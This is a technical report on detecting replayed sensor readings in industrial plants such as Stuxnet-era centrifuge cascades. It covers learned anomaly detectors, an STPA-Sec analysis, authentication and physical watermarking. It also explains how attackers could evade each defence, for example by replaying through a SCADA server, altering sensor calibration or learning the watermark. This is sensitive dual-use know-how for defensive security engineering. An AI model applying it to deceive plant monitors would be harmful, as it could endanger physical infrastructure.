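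Vasili and colleagues also tried to identify which signals were false. They divided the reconstruction error among the signals using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. This correctly marked between 95% and 99% of the duration of every replayed signal, but took about ten seconds to begin recognizing them. The calculation compares each signal with its expected behaviour in an emergency shutdown, so it relies on information that a shutdown has begun. If an attacker also falsified that information, the calculation would use the wrong expected behaviour.

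The detector succeeded because the true and replayed signals disagreed sharply. The movement signals showed the rods going in while the replayed neutron measurements stayed steady. If the attacker had replayed all nine signals, the readings would have matched ordinary operation at constant power, apart from the switches and the repetition. Vasili and colleagues did not test this, but the results from BATADAL and WADI suggest that the detector would have missed most of such a replay.

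An earlier study of the same reactor also relied on one signal being genuine. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) falsified five signals: the neutron population, its rate of change and the positions of the three rods. Their LSTM network predicted one critical signal from the others and compared the prediction with the actual reading. As Vasili and colleagues point out, this works only if the attacker doesn't know which signal is critical and leaves it untouched. A plant might be able to hide the choice of signal from an outsider, but probably not from an attacker who has spent months inside its network.

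Vasili and colleagues describe three other detectors that were designed or tested for replay:

- Wang and colleagues, in 2018, detected replays with an LSTM network even though the attacker had falsified every signal. The falsified signals formed clearly recognizable patterns, which a recording that matches current operation would not.
- Elsaeidy and colleagues, in 2020, trained neural networks on sensor data from smart cities that included labelled attacks. Their detector had therefore seen examples of what it was supposed to find, unlike the ones tested on the water systems and at PUR-1.
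- Gargoum and colleagues, in 2025, first searched a signal for sudden changes of pattern and then used a neural network to check whether the suspicious stretch was a replay. Vasili and colleagues object that this method handles only one signal at a time and can't detect contradictions between signals.

Labelled examples can help only if replays in the plant differ from normal data in some consistent way, such as the jump at the start.

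### How realistic is control of nearly every reading?

Many sensors report through the same device, so a full replay may be easier than it looks from the number of sensors. At Natanz, one infected PLC could replay the readings of up to six cascades, although the separate pressure controllers would have required a different deception.

How hard it is to replay nearly every sensor depends on the plant. The 82 WADI sensors belong to a testbed with three PLCs, so an attacker would need to compromise at most three devices. The town in BATADAL has nine PLCs, and in a real water network the pumping stations and reservoirs may be kilometres apart. To replay nearly everything from the PLCs there, an attacker would have to break into many separate sites and coordinate the recordings.

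The detector usually receives all of its data from the SCADA system, so an attacker could replace every reading at once with a single intrusion into the SCADA server, the archive or the detector's own computer, however many PLCs the plant has. This is probably the most realistic form of full replay against a learned detector. The PLCs' own programs would still receive true readings, and the attacker would need some other way to damage the process.

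Replaying sensor readings requires little knowledge, but keeping the replay unnoticed is harder. Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, which is the best available indication of the effort this took at Natanz. But this is one expert's estimate for one operation, and most plants now considering learned detectors are less isolated than Natanz was.

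Artificial intelligence may be making the first step easier. In August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, the product family that Stuxnet also targeted. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers searched the internet for exposed controllers in the United States, exploited known vulnerabilities, and disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies called this an "active threat" rather than a theoretical risk. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) adds that the attackers used AI both to gain access and afterwards, and lists manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture among the sectors at risk.

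The warning is good evidence that attackers are trying to reach PLCs with the help of AI, and that controllers connected directly to the internet are easy to find, so a plant operator should not assume that only a state with Stuxnet's budget could reach its controllers. The reported attackers did reconnaissance, developed tools and exploited controllers, but neither account describes anyone recording a plant's readings, replaying them for hours or deceiving an anomaly detector. An attacker with access to one exposed PLC would also be in the same position as the single-PLC attacker in the water experiments, whose replay reduced recall considerably on BATADAL and hardly at all on WADI.

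## Which constraints on feedback does an STPA-Sec analysis produce?

An STPA-Sec analysis of a centrifuge cascade with a learned detector produces seven constraints on feedback. The most important requires at least one measurement of each dangerous variable to reach the detector by a path the PLC cannot alter. Such a measurement would have contradicted the false readings in both of Stuxnet's attacks. Proof that the readings were current would have exposed the replay but not an altered calibration.

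This analysis is original to this report. It uses Langner's reconstruction of the plant and adds a hypothetical learned detector. The pressure limit and the other design choices are illustrative.

### From destroyed rotors to a missed shutdown

The loss is the destruction of rotors, and the hazard is gas pressure above its limit while feed gas still flows in. Even a moderate rise in pressure adds stress to the rotors, so the limit has to be well below the pressure at which the gas turns solid. Langner puts that pressure at about 100 millibar (75 torr) at the temperature of the cascade hall, and the Institute for Science and International Security puts it at 130 torr. The institute estimates normal operating pressure at 20 to 30 torr, so a limit of twice the normal pressure is below both figures. The system's one constraint is therefore that the feed must stop whenever the pressure in any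 stage exceeds twice its normal value.

The next step is the control structure.

| Controller or monitor | What it can do | Where its feedback comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | order a shutdown | SCADA screens and the detector's alarms |
| Protection logic in the PLC | stop the feed and isolate centrifuges | readings stored in the PLC |
| Pressure controllers | open the exhaust valves | their own sensors, whose calibration the PLC may be able to change |
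| Learned detector | warn the operators | SCADA, which gets its values from the PLC |
| Maintenance engineers | change programs and calibration, choose the training data | engineering software |

The detector can't move a valve, but its alarms and its silence are both feedback to the operators. Some modern PLCs run small anomaly-detection models themselves, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. "Operational technology" means systems that control physical processes. An intruder in a PLC that runs its own detector could falsify the readings, change the detector and suppress its alarm.

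The main unsafe control action is that the protection logic does not stop the feed while the pressure in a stage is above its limit. The operators can also fail to stop it. Stopping the feed too late, or restarting it before the pressure has fallen, would also be unsafe.

To find out why this might happen, analysts check each feedback path against a list of possible causes. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a control-loop diagram to which Schmittner and colleagues added deliberate causes, including tampered feedback, fabricated sensor signals, replaced sensors and a tampered process model. The diagram mentions replay only for control inputs, so an analyst who followed it literally might not consider replayed sensor readings. Analysts should also ask whether each reading could be old.

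For the cascade, this leads to five main loss scenarios:

- **Replay in the PLC.** The protection logic, the operators and the detector all receive a recorded normal pressure.
- **Altered calibration.** Live sensors report a high pressure as normal, and the pressure controllers receive the false value too.
- **Frozen values.** SCADA continues to pass the last normal values to the operators and the detector.
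- **Falsified training data.** Somebody alters a calibration before engineers collect the training data, so the detector learns the false readings as normal.
- **An ignored contradiction.** A separate gauge shows a high pressure, but the operators trust the other evidence.

The last scenario is more likely than it may seem, because during a replay the operators would have three apparent reasons to distrust the gauge. The screen would show a normal pressure, the protection logic would not have acted, and the detector would be silent. All three depend on the same false readings, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

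### Seven constraints and how to test them

Nourian and Madnick require controllers to receive correct results at all times. That is the right goal, but an engineer can't test it directly. The following constraints are narrower, and each can be checked with a test that a plant could fail.

| Constraint | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Independent measurement: at least one measurement of each dangerous variable reaches the detector by a path the PLC cannot alter. | Disconnect the PLC and check that the reading still arrives. Reconnect it and try to change the gauge's settings from the PLC. |
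| 2. Freshness: the receiver can tell that a reading is current. | Send yesterday's readings and check that the receiver rejects them. |
| 3. Response: commands and physical responses agree. | Replay a recording, move a valve and check that the missing response raises an alarm. |
| 4. Calibration: staff check calibration changes from outside the PLC. | Change one setting without permission and check that staff find it. |
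| 5. Training data: the data that define normal have the same protection as live readings. | Try to add falsified readings to the training data. |
| 6. Silence: nobody treats a silent detector as evidence of safety for a hazard it cannot observe independently. | Search the displays and procedures for any step that relies on the absence of an alarm. |
| 7. Disagreement: a disagreement between sources triggers a defined response. | Create a disagreement during a drill and time the response. |

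If a test falsifies readings, engineers should run it on spare equipment or during a planned shutdown, so that a failed test doesn't endanger the plant.

#### Freshness and calibration

A timestamp shows that a reading is current only if the attacker cannot forge the timestamp. An infected PLC could put the current time on an old reading, so the timestamp has to come from the sensor or another device that the PLC does not control. The clocks also need protection, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends a common time for all devices, more than one time source, and authenticated time signals where someone might tamper with them.

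A calibration check must not rely on what the PLC reports about itself, because Stuxnet showed engineers a clean copy of an infected program. Staff could instead read the settings directly from the sensor and compare them with a protected copy. NIST describes comparing files by calculating a short fingerprint, called a hash, when a file is new and again later. If the hashes match, the settings have not changed since then, but somebody still has to apply a known pressure to the sensor to find out whether the settings were right in the first place.

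#### Training data

Engineers should accept new training data for a detector only after they have checked the calibration and compared the readings with an independent measurement. If somebody alters a calibration and the detector then retrains itself, the false readings become part of its baseline for normal operation. Retraining is still useful because plants change. NIST notes that some anomaly detectors update their baseline automatically, which reduces false alarms, and CISA recommends refining models with new plant data.

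The data may also need to be kept secret. CISA warns that attackers could use a central collection of operational data to plan more targeted damage. An attacker who wants to replay readings could also take them from such an archive, which holds recordings from every hour of the day and every operating condition.

In a NIST example, a power plant's managers rate the integrity of sensor data as highly important but see no potential harm in a loss of confidentiality. The confidentiality rating is too lenient for a plant concerned about replay. But keeping sensor data secret would not have stopped Stuxnet, which made its own recording inside the PLC.

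#### Silence and disagreement

CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI misses. A display can reduce this risk by distinguishing "no anomaly found" from "no independent pressure measurement". If both show the same green light, adding the detector could make the plant less safe, because operators might ignore an odd gauge reading they would once have investigated.

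The response to a disagreement has to take effect before the pressure reaches its limit of twice normal. If the pressure rose steadily to five times normal in two hours, it would reach that limit after 30 minutes, so an alarm at 1.5 times normal would leave 15 minutes to respond. NIST similarly advises that alarms at remote sites should sound early enough for staff to get there and act.

The response also has to work without relying on the PLC. Because Stuxnet blocked the plant program's commands, the operators would have needed a shutdown switch with its own connection to the feed valve.

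If a disagreement between the two sources triggers an automatic shutdown, an intruder who could falsify either one could stop the plant at any time. This is a conflict between safety and security requirements, and Liew and colleagues criticize existing STPA-based methods for barely addressing such conflicts. A reasonable compromise for the cascade is to stop the feed first, which is easy to reverse, and to send a technician to read a local gauge before dumping the gas.

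### What the constraints would have exposed in Stuxnet

The table applies each constraint separately to a plant like Natanz, covering both rotor speed and pressure. It leaves out the recording of normal readings because copying values changes nothing these constraints would detect. Langner inferred that the calibration was altered, but this has not been established.

| Constraint | Centrifuge valves closed | Readings replayed | Calibration altered | Rotor speeds changed and old readings shown | Reason |
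|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | yes | yes | yes | yes | The true pressure or speed would have arrived by another path. |
| Freshness | no | yes | no | yes | Replayed and frozen readings are old, but a miscalibrated reading is new. |
| Response | no | only after a new command | only after a new command | only after a new command | The false readings could not respond to a command. |
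| Calibration | no | no | yes | no | Only this step changed how sensors convert their signals. |
| Training data | no | no | no | no | Stuxnet did not need to change any training data. |
| Silence | no | no | no | no | This constraint prevents false reassurance but does not detect anything. |
| Disagreement | no | no | no | no | Another constraint has to reveal the disagreement first. |

The independent measurement would have revealed the closed valves only indirectly, when the pressure rose. The pressure controllers' own sensors came close to meeting this constraint, but if Langner is right about the calibration, they would have passed only the first half of the test.

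Most of the other positive results are also conditional. To work, the freshness check would have had to run outside the infected PLC. A yearly calibration check would probably have missed a change that lasted only the two hours or so of an overpressure attack.

The last three constraints matter even though they would not have exposed any of the steps. If an independent gauge had shown five times the normal pressure, operators without a rule for handling conflicting readings might have called a technician to repair the gauge while the pressure continued to rise.

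#### A correctly signed reading can still be false

Suppose a digital pressure sensor signs each reading and adds the time. Its range runs from 0 to 10 times the normal pressure, and it uses the usual current between 4 and 20 milliamps internally. At five times the normal pressure, the current is 12 mA, and the correct conversion is

10 × (12 − 4) / 16 = 5.

An intruder has altered the calibration so that every current converts to a pressure of 1. The sensor therefore signs a normal pressure reading. The signature is valid, the timestamp is correct and nobody has changed the message in transit. The reading passes every freshness test but is wrong by a factor of five.

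The sensor could instead sign the measured current of 12 mA before converting it. A separate computer with its own protected copy of the calibration would then calculate the correct pressure. This would defeat an attacker who can change only the conversion. It would not help if the sensing element were damaged or blocked, because the current would already be wrong. To detect that fault, the plant needs either a second measurement or a test with a known pressure.

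### How published analyses treat false sensor data

Other researchers have applied STPA-Sec and its variants to different systems. Liew and colleagues report that Schmittner and colleagues applied their extended list of causes to a vehicle's battery management system, and that later work applied it to a train's brakes. Liew and colleagues analysed a commercial system that monitors and controls home batteries through the cloud. In the shared diagram, false sensor data is one of many causes.

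An analyst can easily derive the constraints on independent measurement, freshness and calibration from that diagram, because it includes wrong, delayed and tampered feedback. It has no entry for training data. The closest is a tampered process model, since the training data determine what the detector treats as normal. An analyst who includes the detector but not the archive it learned from could easily miss tampering with the training data.

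Researchers also disagree about whether analysts need to know why a reading is false. Liew and colleagues describe SAFE, a method by Procter and colleagues that considers only the effects of seven kinds of erroneous input, not their causes. Liew and colleagues object that knowing the causes helps engineers choose cheaper measures. If nobody could inject messages on a certain cable, for example, making the cable reliable might be enough.

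Both sides are partly right about old readings. The freshness constraint is the same for a crashed program and a deliberate replay, which supports SAFE. But protection against an attacker has to be much stronger, because a crashed program can be detected with a simple counter, while an intruder who controls the PLC could keep the counter running during a replay.

### How official guidance compares

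NIST warns that many sensors and other field devices cannot prove their identity, so attackers may be able to replay, modify or invent their data. It suggests that plants consider a separate network for monitoring these devices, or a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment.

The separate network fits the constraint on independent measurement. If it reads the signal before the PLC does, it would reveal a replay in the PLC's memory. The digital twin is weaker. As NIST describes it, the twin compares live sensor readings with a model of normal behaviour, so if those readings come from an infected PLC, it has the same weakness as a learned detector. NIST suggests that a twin could catch an advanced attack that other defences had missed, but this holds only if the twin receives some true information.

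NIST also explains that engineers traditionally keep safety systems fully independent of the main control system, while some newer designs combine the two. A combined design could give a skilled attacker access to both. This supports giving the cascade's shutdown command a separate path, as well as its pressure reading.

In part 3-3 of the industrial security standard IEC 62443, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019) groups the requirements for a complete control system under seven headings, one of which is system integrity. The integrity requirements include protecting messages in transit and detecting unauthorized changes to software and information. From the second of four security levels up, systems must also protect communication sessions, which helps against replayed messages.

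These requirements overlap with the constraints on freshness and calibration, but protecting messages alone would not reveal a replay in the PLC's own memory.

The standard also requires outputs to go to a predefined state if an attack prevents normal operation. A plant can switch an output off, hold its last good value or set it to a fixed value. Holding the last value would be dangerous for the cascade because an open feed valve would stay open. The constraint on disagreement must therefore specify the safe state for each valve.

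A draft amendment to part 4-2 (IEC, 2026) would change the clauses on communication integrity, input validation and deterministic output for individual components. Input validation that checks only format and range is unlikely to detect a replay, because genuine old readings pass both checks.

CISA's guidance is the most relevant to learned detectors, but it doesn't discuss replay. It comes closest when it recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. This is good advice, but a detector that runs continuously needs the independent reading as a permanent input, not only when a technician decides to check.

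CISA also recommends sending data out of the plant in one direction only, so that intruders cannot get in through an AI system. But a one-way link still transmits false readings as well as true ones, so it would have to start at a separate sensor to satisfy the constraint on independent measurement.

CISA also recommends falling back on conventional automation or manual control when an AI system performs poorly. That works if the model has failed. But if an infected PLC sent the model false readings, the conventional automation in that PLC would use the same readings, and so would operators who relied on its screens. The plant's fallback plan should therefore cover faulty models and faulty data separately.

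### Which constraint should a plant meet first?

A serious objection to STPA-Sec is that it doesn't give probabilities, so a plant that can't afford all seven constraints gets no guidance on which to implement first. A separate gauge for each of the 15 stages in every cascade would cost money that the plant could instead spend on keeping intruders out.

Supporters can reply that reliable probabilities for such attacks do not exist. Langner calls Stuxnet history's first true cyber weapon, so an analyst in 2007 had no earlier cases from which to estimate how often such attacks occur. An analyst who multiplied severity by probability might have dismissed the threat. NIST acknowledges that threats are hard to predict even with historical data. But this reply justifies only leaving out exact figures. NIST still recommends sorting threats by likelihood and consequence, and contrasts frequent, minor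 events, such as scans of an internet-connected system, with rare, severe ones, such as a state disrupting a supply chain.

Analysts can also rank the scenarios afterwards. Liew and colleagues report that, in a study of train brakes, researchers used a second method, FMVEA (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis), to assess the likelihood and severity of their scenarios. The ranking gives managers an order of priority, but it depends on estimates that STPA-Sec avoids.

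Another method, Friedberg and colleagues' STPA-SafeSec, derives priorities largely from the structure of the system. It maps each constraint to the components where an intruder could violate it. Analysts should study a component in depth sooner if it could violate more constraints or more critical ones. Liew and colleagues object that it is unclear how the method defines threats or their likelihood.

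The basic idea works for the cascade even without likelihoods. An infected PLC could deceive the protection logic, the operators, the detector and perhaps the pressure controllers. An infected SCADA server could deceive the operators and the detector, but the protection logic would still receive true readings. The PLC therefore deserves attention first. This ranking considers only how far the deception would spread, so a plant whose SCADA server is much easier to reach might reasonably start there.

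For the cascade, the constraint on silence is a sensible one to implement first because it requires little more than changes to displays and procedures. The independent measurement and the response to disagreement should come next, together, since a gauge that nobody acts on does not protect the rotors. NIST advises plants to use risk to decide where they need such safeguards, for example in the most critical process. The first gauge could therefore go near the feed, where Stuxnet's own code measured the rising pressure.

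## Can a detector tell that correct-looking readings are old?

A detector can reliably recognize an old reading only if current readings have to contain something that did not exist when the attacker made the recording. This can be a random number in the message or the plant's response to a random command. Both methods rely on a secret and fail if the intruder controls the device that holds it, so at a plant like Natanz the secret would have had to stay out of the PLC. Tests that only examine the readings are easier to add, but they catch only careless replays.

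| Technique | What the plant needs | Where an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for repetition | an archive of exact readings | anywhere on the path of the readings, with a long or slightly altered recording |
| Noise fingerprint | a model of the process and a record of each sensor's noise | anywhere the attacker can record that sensor |
| Authentication | sensors that can hold a secret key | in the sensor, or in the receiver after the check |
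| Watermark | commands that can vary at random and a model of the response | anywhere the attacker can read the watermark, such as the PLC that generates it |

### Searching for exact repetition

Suppose a pressure reading takes four equally likely values and successive readings are independent. The probability that 21 readings exactly repeat the previous 21 is 4⁻²¹, or about 2 in 10 trillion. A detector that checked for such a repeat every second would raise a false alarm about once in 140,000 years, but it would detect Stuxnet's loop after 42 seconds. The detector has to check several lengths because SCADA may not read the PLC every second. If SCADA read it every five seconds, the pattern would repeat after 105 seconds.

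Real readings change slowly, which makes chance repeats more likely. With only two equally likely values, a false alarm would occur about every 24 days. A constant signal such as rotor speed repeats all the time, so the test would be useless for it.

If a recording is as long as the attack, as in the replays by Erba and colleagues, it doesn't need to loop. A detector could still find the original readings in the archive if they were stored exactly. A year of readings at one per second has about 31.5 million starting points. Comparing the latest 21 readings with the archive at every starting point, once per second, would produce about four chance matches a week. Comparing 40 readings would produce almost none.

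The attacker can defeat either search by changing the last digit of some readings. Searching is still worthwhile because it needs no new equipment and would have exposed the one replay loop an attacker is known to have used.

### Noise that identifies a sensor

Two sensors of the same model produce slightly different noise. *NoiSense* (2017) uses these differences as hardware fingerprints to detect falsified measurements. *Noise Matters* (2018), by Chuadhry Mujeeb Ahmed and co-authors, combines the sensor's noise with the process's noise. Its detector subtracts a model's prediction from each reading and compares the statistics of the remainder, such as its spread, with a stored record for that sensor.

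The fingerprint can expose a computed reading with the wrong noise or a reading from a substituted sensor. It shows which sensor took a measurement but not when, because a replay from the same sensor carries the same fingerprint. The remainder soon matches the one from the day of the recording.

Noise can change as a device wears, as Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022) point out in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*. A recording from years ago might therefore no longer match the device's current noise. But Stuxnet started its replay as soon as it had finished recording, so the noise would probably not have had time to change.

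### Counters, timestamps and challenges

A sensor with a secret key can attach a message authentication code, a short number calculated from the message and the key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. This doesn't stop a replay by itself, because an old message still has a valid code. The message also needs a part that changes:

- **Counter.** The sensor numbers its messages, and the receiver rejects any number it has already accepted. This needs no clock, but an intruder could delay every message by an hour and deliver them in the right order.
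- **Timestamp.** The receiver rejects messages that are too old, including delayed ones. The sensor and the receiver both need clocks that the intruder can't change.
- **Challenge.** The receiver sends a new random number, and the sensor includes it in the authenticated reply. The reply can't be older than the challenge. This needs a link in both directions, and the sensor has to take its measurement after the challenge arrives.

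As with signed readings, the key has to stay out of the PLC, or the attack code could put a recorded pressure into a new message that passes all three checks. Without the key, an infected PLC could still withhold messages, but the receiver can raise an alarm when messages are missing. The attacker would then have to compromise the sensor or the receiver, or interfere with the sensor physically. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of heating a temperature sensor.

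Many plants can't tell that a reading is old using their present equipment. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) describes most industrial protocols as lacking security by design. The DNP3 protocol has an extension that authenticates messages. PROFIsafe, a safety layer for the PROFINET protocol, protects against transmission errors but not against deliberate changes.

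Jovanov (2018), in *Secure Control of Cyber-Physical Systems with Intermittent Data Authentication*, considers systems that authenticate data only some of the time. In a centrifuge cascade, the time between authentications would have to be much shorter than the roughly 30 minutes that a steadily rising pressure might take to reach its limit.

A lighter alternative is to distort the signal at the sensor with a secret filter and reverse the distortion at the receiver. *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2020) describes filters that change over time, so an old recording no longer matches the receiver's current filter. The distortion doesn't disturb the process. But if the PLC is the receiver, an intruder there can replace the restored readings.

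Challenges can also be physical. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry et al., 2016) uses them to authenticate sensors that emit a signal and measure what returns. An ordinary pressure sensor emits no signal, but a controller can pose the challenge through the plant itself.

### A random signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, the watermark, to the controller's commands. Replayed readings show the plant's response to an old watermark instead of the current one. Some methods use no watermark, such as the spectral analysis in *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015), but they can have little to detect when the control loop is stable.

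The pressure vessel from the earlier derivation shows how this works. The controller now adds a random number ω(t), with mean zero and variance q, to each command:

u(t) = K z(t) + ω(t).

The Kalman filter knows this number and includes its effect in the next prediction:

x̂(t+1) = (A + BK) [(I − LC) x̂(t) + L y(t)] + B ω(t).

When the recorded readings were new, the filter made its predictions x̂′(t) in the same way, but with other random numbers, ω′(t). Let e(t) be the gap between the current prediction and the old one. Subtracting the two equations gives

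e(t+1) = Γ e(t) + B [ω(t) − ω′(t)].

Without a watermark, only Γ e(t) remains and the gap fades. With one, each step adds a new random difference. For the vessel, Γ is 0.4 and B is 1, so the variance of the gap settles at

2q / (1 − Γ²) = 2.38 q.

The factor of 2 appears because the current watermark and the old one in the recording contribute equally. The gap adds to the ordinary residual, whose variance H is (0.1 bar)². If the watermark has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, replay raises the average detection score from 1 to 3.38. This is the one-sensor case of a theorem in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

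Adjusting the valve this way makes the pressure less steady, raising its variance by q / (1 − (A + BK)²), or 2.78 q. The table assumes a process disturbance of 0.05 bar and sensor noise of 0.07 bar, which fit the values used earlier, and a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.5%. All columns except the second give standard deviations, and the valve adjustment is expressed as the pressure change it would cause.

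| Watermark | Probability of an alarm at each replayed reading | Pressure fluctuation | Valve adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5% | 0.10 bar | 0.02 bar |
| 0.05 bar | 2.6% | 0.13 bar | 0.06 bar |
| 0.10 bar | 12.7% | 0.19 bar | 0.11 bar |
| 0.20 bar | 38.7% | 0.35 bar | 0.21 bar |

A watermark of 0.1 bar makes the detector 25 times as likely to raise an alarm at a replayed reading, but it doubles the pressure fluctuation and makes the valve move about six times as far. With the same watermark and the same false-alarm rate per test, a detector that adds up the scores of ten readings would flag about two-thirds of the tests during a replay.

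The detector can also look for the watermark directly, because it has access to the random numbers. In normal operation, the residual is uncorrelated with the latest random number. During a replay, the correlation in the vessel would be −0.54, because the filter's prediction includes a response to that number and the replayed readings do not. Over 60 readings, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between −0.26 and 0.26. The dissertation *Secure Detection in Cyberphysical Control Systems* (2014) develops a related test, which correlates the received readings with the output of a simulation that includes the watermark. Weerakkody and colleagues note that such a test can help distinguish attacks from ordinary faults.

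#### Reducing the cost

*Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) treats the watermark as a trade-off between control quality and detection. Both the loss of control quality and the rise in the average score are proportional to the watermark's variance, so the ratio between them is fixed in a plant with one input. A plant with several inputs has more choice, because a watermark may degrade control less on one valve than on another. The dissertation proves that one random signal, divided among the inputs in the right proportions, is enough, and demonstrates this on a simulated chemical plant.

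Detecting replayed readings can raise the control cost substantially. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with two pumps. Their main replay example allowed a 30% higher control cost, with a false-alarm probability of 5%. They also examined increases of up to 100%.

Adding the watermark only part of the time also reduces its burden. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit the average number of times the controller adds it, using thresholds on the estimated probability of an attack. The controller can't leave the watermark off until the readings look suspicious, because a good replay may never look suspicious without it.

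All of these calculations need a model of the plant. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) estimates a model of an unknown linear plant during operation and proves that the resulting watermark converges to the optimal one. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermark design to nonlinear plants, but the method has so far been tested only in simulations.

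### A guarantee for any false reading

Mo and Sinopoli began with replayed recordings, but an attacker might alter readings in other ways. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) ask what any group of malicious sensors could do without being detected. In their system, each valve or motor adds its own private random signal, then checks whether the reported readings contain the expected response to that signal.

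In the simplest case, the valve calculates the part of each reported pressure change that the ordinary command doesn't explain, then checks two long-run averages. Suppose the natural disturbance has a variance of 0.0025, the private signal has a variance of 0.01, and the controller uses only the latest reading.

| Average square of the unexplained change | Honest sensor | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| with the private signal's effect left in | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
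| with the private signal's effect subtracted | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

The replay passes the first check because the old random signal was as large as the current one, but it fails the second because subtracting the wrong signal adds variance instead of removing it.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under suitable conditions, sensors that pass such tests can add only distortion with zero average power, even if every sensor is malicious. But the average is over unlimited time, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a harmful two-hour attack. They therefore also describe statistical tests with a limited delay and a controlled false-alarm rate, which matter more to a plant.

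The theorem assumes honest valves and motors, a secure communication network and a linear plant whose behaviour the defender knows. Stuxnet would have violated the first assumption if the PLC had generated the private signal, because its code controlled the PLC's outputs. A signal generated in the valve itself would have been harder for that code to reach.

### Watermarks in experiments

Ahmed and colleagues tested a watermark on WADI, the water distribution testbed from the earlier experiments, where an attacker could steal water and hide the loss by replaying the sensor readings. The valves feeding six tanks normally adjusted themselves to a flow of 0.15 cubic metres per hour. To add the watermark, the researchers overrode this control and set each valve to random positions between 25% and 45% open. They avoided smaller openings because these changed the flow too little to measure reliably,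 and larger ones because the flow was already close to its maximum.

A statistical test then compared the distribution of the residuals with their distribution without a watermark. If the two matched, the test flagged a replay. The table gives the share of replayed samples the test detected.

| Readings per sample | Five of the tanks | Sixth tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 60 | 72–91% | 57% |
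| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

At one reading per second, a sample of 250 takes about four minutes, which would be fast enough for a two-hour attack like Stuxnet's. The 100% detection rate is uncertain because a run left only 120 minutes of usable time, enough for 28 full samples. A test with a true detection rate of 90% would detect all 28 about one time in twenty.

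A more serious weakness is that the attacker replayed readings recorded before the researchers turned on the watermark. The test checks whether readings look watermarked, not whether they contain the current watermark. An attacker who recorded after the watermark was on would have had readings with the right distribution. Ahmed and colleagues leave that case to future work. The natural remedy would be a test that compares each reading with the random signal at that moment.

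The experiment also shows that the method doesn't suit valves that can only be open or shut, because they can't carry a small random signal. That rules out much of the equipment in a centrifuge cascade. Frequent movement also uses energy and wears out parts, though Ahmed and colleagues cite modern pneumatic valves that last more than 200 million cycles, or about 380 years at one cycle a minute.

#### Learned detectors with a watermark

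In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to adjust a watermark's strength, keeping it low in normal operation and raising it when the detector's output suggests an attack. They tested the method on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated spring system and a real stepper motor. It detected replays faster and disturbed control less than the alternatives they compared it with. Engineers still have to fit a model to data from normal operation and tune the method for each process.

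The closest test of a learned detector is in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the attacker replaced its camera images with recorded ones. One neural network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and another predicted how these numbers would change under the watermarked commands. Both learned only from normal operation. The detector added up the differences between prediction and image and converted the total into a probability of attack.

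| Result in 30 runs | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay detected after it began, with no earlier alarm | 0 | 29 |
| False alarm in a run without an attack | 0 | 6 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds. The detector had access to the commands in both conditions, but it detected no replays without the random signal. This supports the theory that a learned detector can accept a good recording even when it has learned how the process normally behaves.

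The false alarms are a serious problem. They occurred in six of 30 runs, or 20%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. A robot can easily stop and start again, but the operators of an enrichment plant or a refinery would not tolerate a needless shutdown in one run out of five. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs without automatic stopping, and automatic stopping prevented this. The stop relied on joint sensors that the attacker could not falsify.

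### What if the attacker can read the watermark?

The main objection to watermarking is that it assumes the attacker can't see the random signal. If the false readings contain the effect of the current watermark instead of an old one, the new random differences disappear from the equation for the gap, and the gap fades as if there were no watermark.

Rubio-Hernán and colleagues prove that Mo and Sinopoli's detector can't find an attacker who knows the watermark exactly. They also show in a simulated chemical process that an attacker who reads both commands and measurements may be able to work out the watermark. Such an attacker must produce false readings that respond to the watermark as the plant would, which a recording can't do. The watermark therefore still makes the attack harder, but Stuxnet's developers had the resources to do this, and their code on the PLC could read the PLC's commands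 and the true sensor readings.

Rubio-Hernán and colleagues respond with a detector that uses several watermarks, which detected both kinds of attacker in their simulations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that an attacker needs time to collect enough samples to learn a new pattern, and the delay would expose the attack. Both replies are reasonable against an attacker who listens to the network, but they are much weaker against malicious code running on the PLC that generates the watermark, because that code can read each random number before the valve moves.

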